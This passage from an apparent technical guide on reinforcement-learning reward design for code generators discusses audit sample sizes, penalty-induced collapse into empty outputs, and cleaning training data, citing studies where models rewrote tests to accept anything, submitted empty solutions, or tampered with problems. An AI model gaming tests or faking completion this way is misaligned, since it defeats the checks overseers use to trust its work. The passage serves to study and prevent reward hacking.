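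$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of 300 programs finds no degenerate ones, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of degenerate programs is below about 0.99%.

| Programs read, none degenerate | True rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even when an audit finds cases, it gives only a rough estimate of their rate. For example, four degenerate guesses in 700 programs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 1.5%.

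These figures assume independent samples. Degenerate programs often cluster on the hardest tasks, so reading four programs for each of 75 tasks can be much less informative than reading one for each of 300. In the worst case, either all four programs for a task are degenerate or none are, so the sample is equivalent to only 75 independent programs, and the limit is 3.9% instead of 1%.

The random sample should not include programs chosen for being the shortest or highest-scoring, because they can't be used to estimate how common a shortcut is. The audit's results also apply only to the checkpoint that produced the programs. A shortcut found in fewer than 1% of programs can spread quickly if the reward favours it, so the audit needs repeating during the run.

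### When penalties cause the collapse

A penalty meant to stop a generator from taking shortcuts can make it write nothing. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems with a penalty for suspected cheating. Averaged over ten runs, the share of attempts with an empty solution file was 41% after 120 updates, 74% after 240 and 90% after 360. Without a penalty, it was 0% after 120 updates.

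The researchers suggest that the penalty on honest code may have exceeded the reward for passing the tests. In nine of the ten runs, at least 88% of the files were empty at the end, but in the other only 20% were, so a single healthy run is weak evidence that a penalty is safe.

Suppose passing the tests scores 1, failing scores 0, and an empty file scores 0 with no penalty. If an honest attempt passes with probability p and the penalty wrongly deducts an average of d from it, its average score is p − d, so writing code is worthwhile only if p is greater than d. With a 25% chance of passing, an average penalty of 0.3 is enough to make an empty file the best choice. The Prolog study had a similar fault, since it scored no answer above a wrong answer.

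Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained with a penalty and no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. They recommend keeping the task reward as the main signal and penalising only specific bad actions, such as deleting a database. Penalising unproductive steps would be a mistake, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

Several small penalties can add up to the same problem. *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on learning from unverified real-world feedback, penalised a model for faults including repetition, low diversity, copied text and empty responses. The model began echoing its prompt, apparently because more original responses risked several penalties at once. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% restored the balance. The paper suggests keeping the total penalty to at most half of a typical reward.

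Another solution is to penalize attempts that submit nothing. Ma and colleagues give a reward between 0 and 1 to an honest but incomplete proof, and −1.5 to an attempt that never submits anything. Any honest submission therefore gets a higher reward than no submission, even for a model that rarely succeeds.

### Recovering from a collapse

Once the reward is fixed, it seldom makes sense to continue training from the collapsed generator. If the generator writes almost only blank files, a better reward gives them all the same low score, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. In the invented run, only 1% of programs pass the hidden tests at update 300. If successes are spread evenly over the tasks, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct program, compared with 30% at update 100, when the pass rate is 14%.

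The designer should therefore return to an earlier checkpoint, chosen by its hidden-test pass rate and its share of trivial programs. Update 100 is a reasonable choice if the new reward rejects blank files, since training will then reduce their 8% share. Otherwise the original model is safer. If the run updated its reference model, the designer must restore an earlier version of that too, or the KL penalty will keep the generator close to the collapsed version.

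Next, the designer revises the reward, adds the degenerate programs from the failed run to the set of null programs, and repeats the null-program test on the new reward.

The tests may also need repair. Wu and colleagues checked 150 of their synthetic tasks by hand and found wrong expected outputs in 12.7% of them. Nearly all of these errors were empty outputs, which a program that prints nothing would match, so they added a filter that rejects tests with empty expected outputs. *Klear-CodeTest* drops any task whose only public test appears in the question, because a model could copy the answer.

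### Removing bad examples from the training data

If a generator learns from examples before or between rounds of reinforcement learning, the designer must also remove degenerate programs from those examples. *Countdown-Code* shows that a very small share of bad examples can matter. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by changing the problem or the test. Changing the problem or the test is tampering, but examples of it get through an automatic filter just as degenerate programs do.

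The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it could not find a solution. The filter could not remove them because it relied on the same test.

They then trained smaller models on these answers and afterwards applied reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the test. After the first stage, the models hardly ever cheated. Cheating returned within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B it eventually reached 80% to 90% of answers. Both models also solved fewer puzzles than before. In one printed answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct submits an empty string as its solution and rewrites the test to accept anything. The same model did not learn to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning without the o4-mini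 examples.

Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. But Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% after training on a smaller set of 2,000 examples, 5% of them bad. That set had only 100 bad examples, compared with 190 in the original, which suggests that their share matters more than their number.

When the researchers removed the bad examples and repeated the same training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy they tried. A penalty for passing without solving the puzzle also worked fairly well. It never applied to honest answers, so it did not encourage the model to stop answering. A strict instruction not to cheat also stopped the cheating, but the model then solved no puzzles.

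Sampling the model just before reinforcement learning would have given little warning, since it hardly ever cheated at that point. Reading the training examples would have worked better. With 1.2% of them bad, a random sample of 300 would have had a 97% chance of including at least one bad example, compared with 45% for a sample of 50.

Cleaning requires a stricter check than the original filter, but the designer only has to run it once. Where no such check exists, a reward learned from the examples may help. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with 10% bad demonstrations and added a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations. Its model cheated very little and solved almost as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward. The paper warns that this will not always prevent cheating.

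### A stronger start or easier tasks

If the cleaned-up run begins to collapse again, the tasks are probably too hard for the generator. A stronger starting model helps, as it did in the *Kevin* experiments. Wu and colleagues also found that, under the same reinforcement learning settings, the starting model with better supervised training earned higher rewards.

The alternative is to make the task set easier. *Klear-CodeTest* drops tasks that a small model never solves in several attempts. These may be the tasks that would teach the generator most, so the designer should try them again once the generator has improved.

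Some tasks remain unsolved because they require a step that the generator never tries. Li and Shi built one in which an agent had to request access before writing to a protected file. If it did not, the write appeared to succeed but changed nothing. The agent never made the request, even when the prompt explained the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. After they added one worked demonstration, the agent solved every held-out task.
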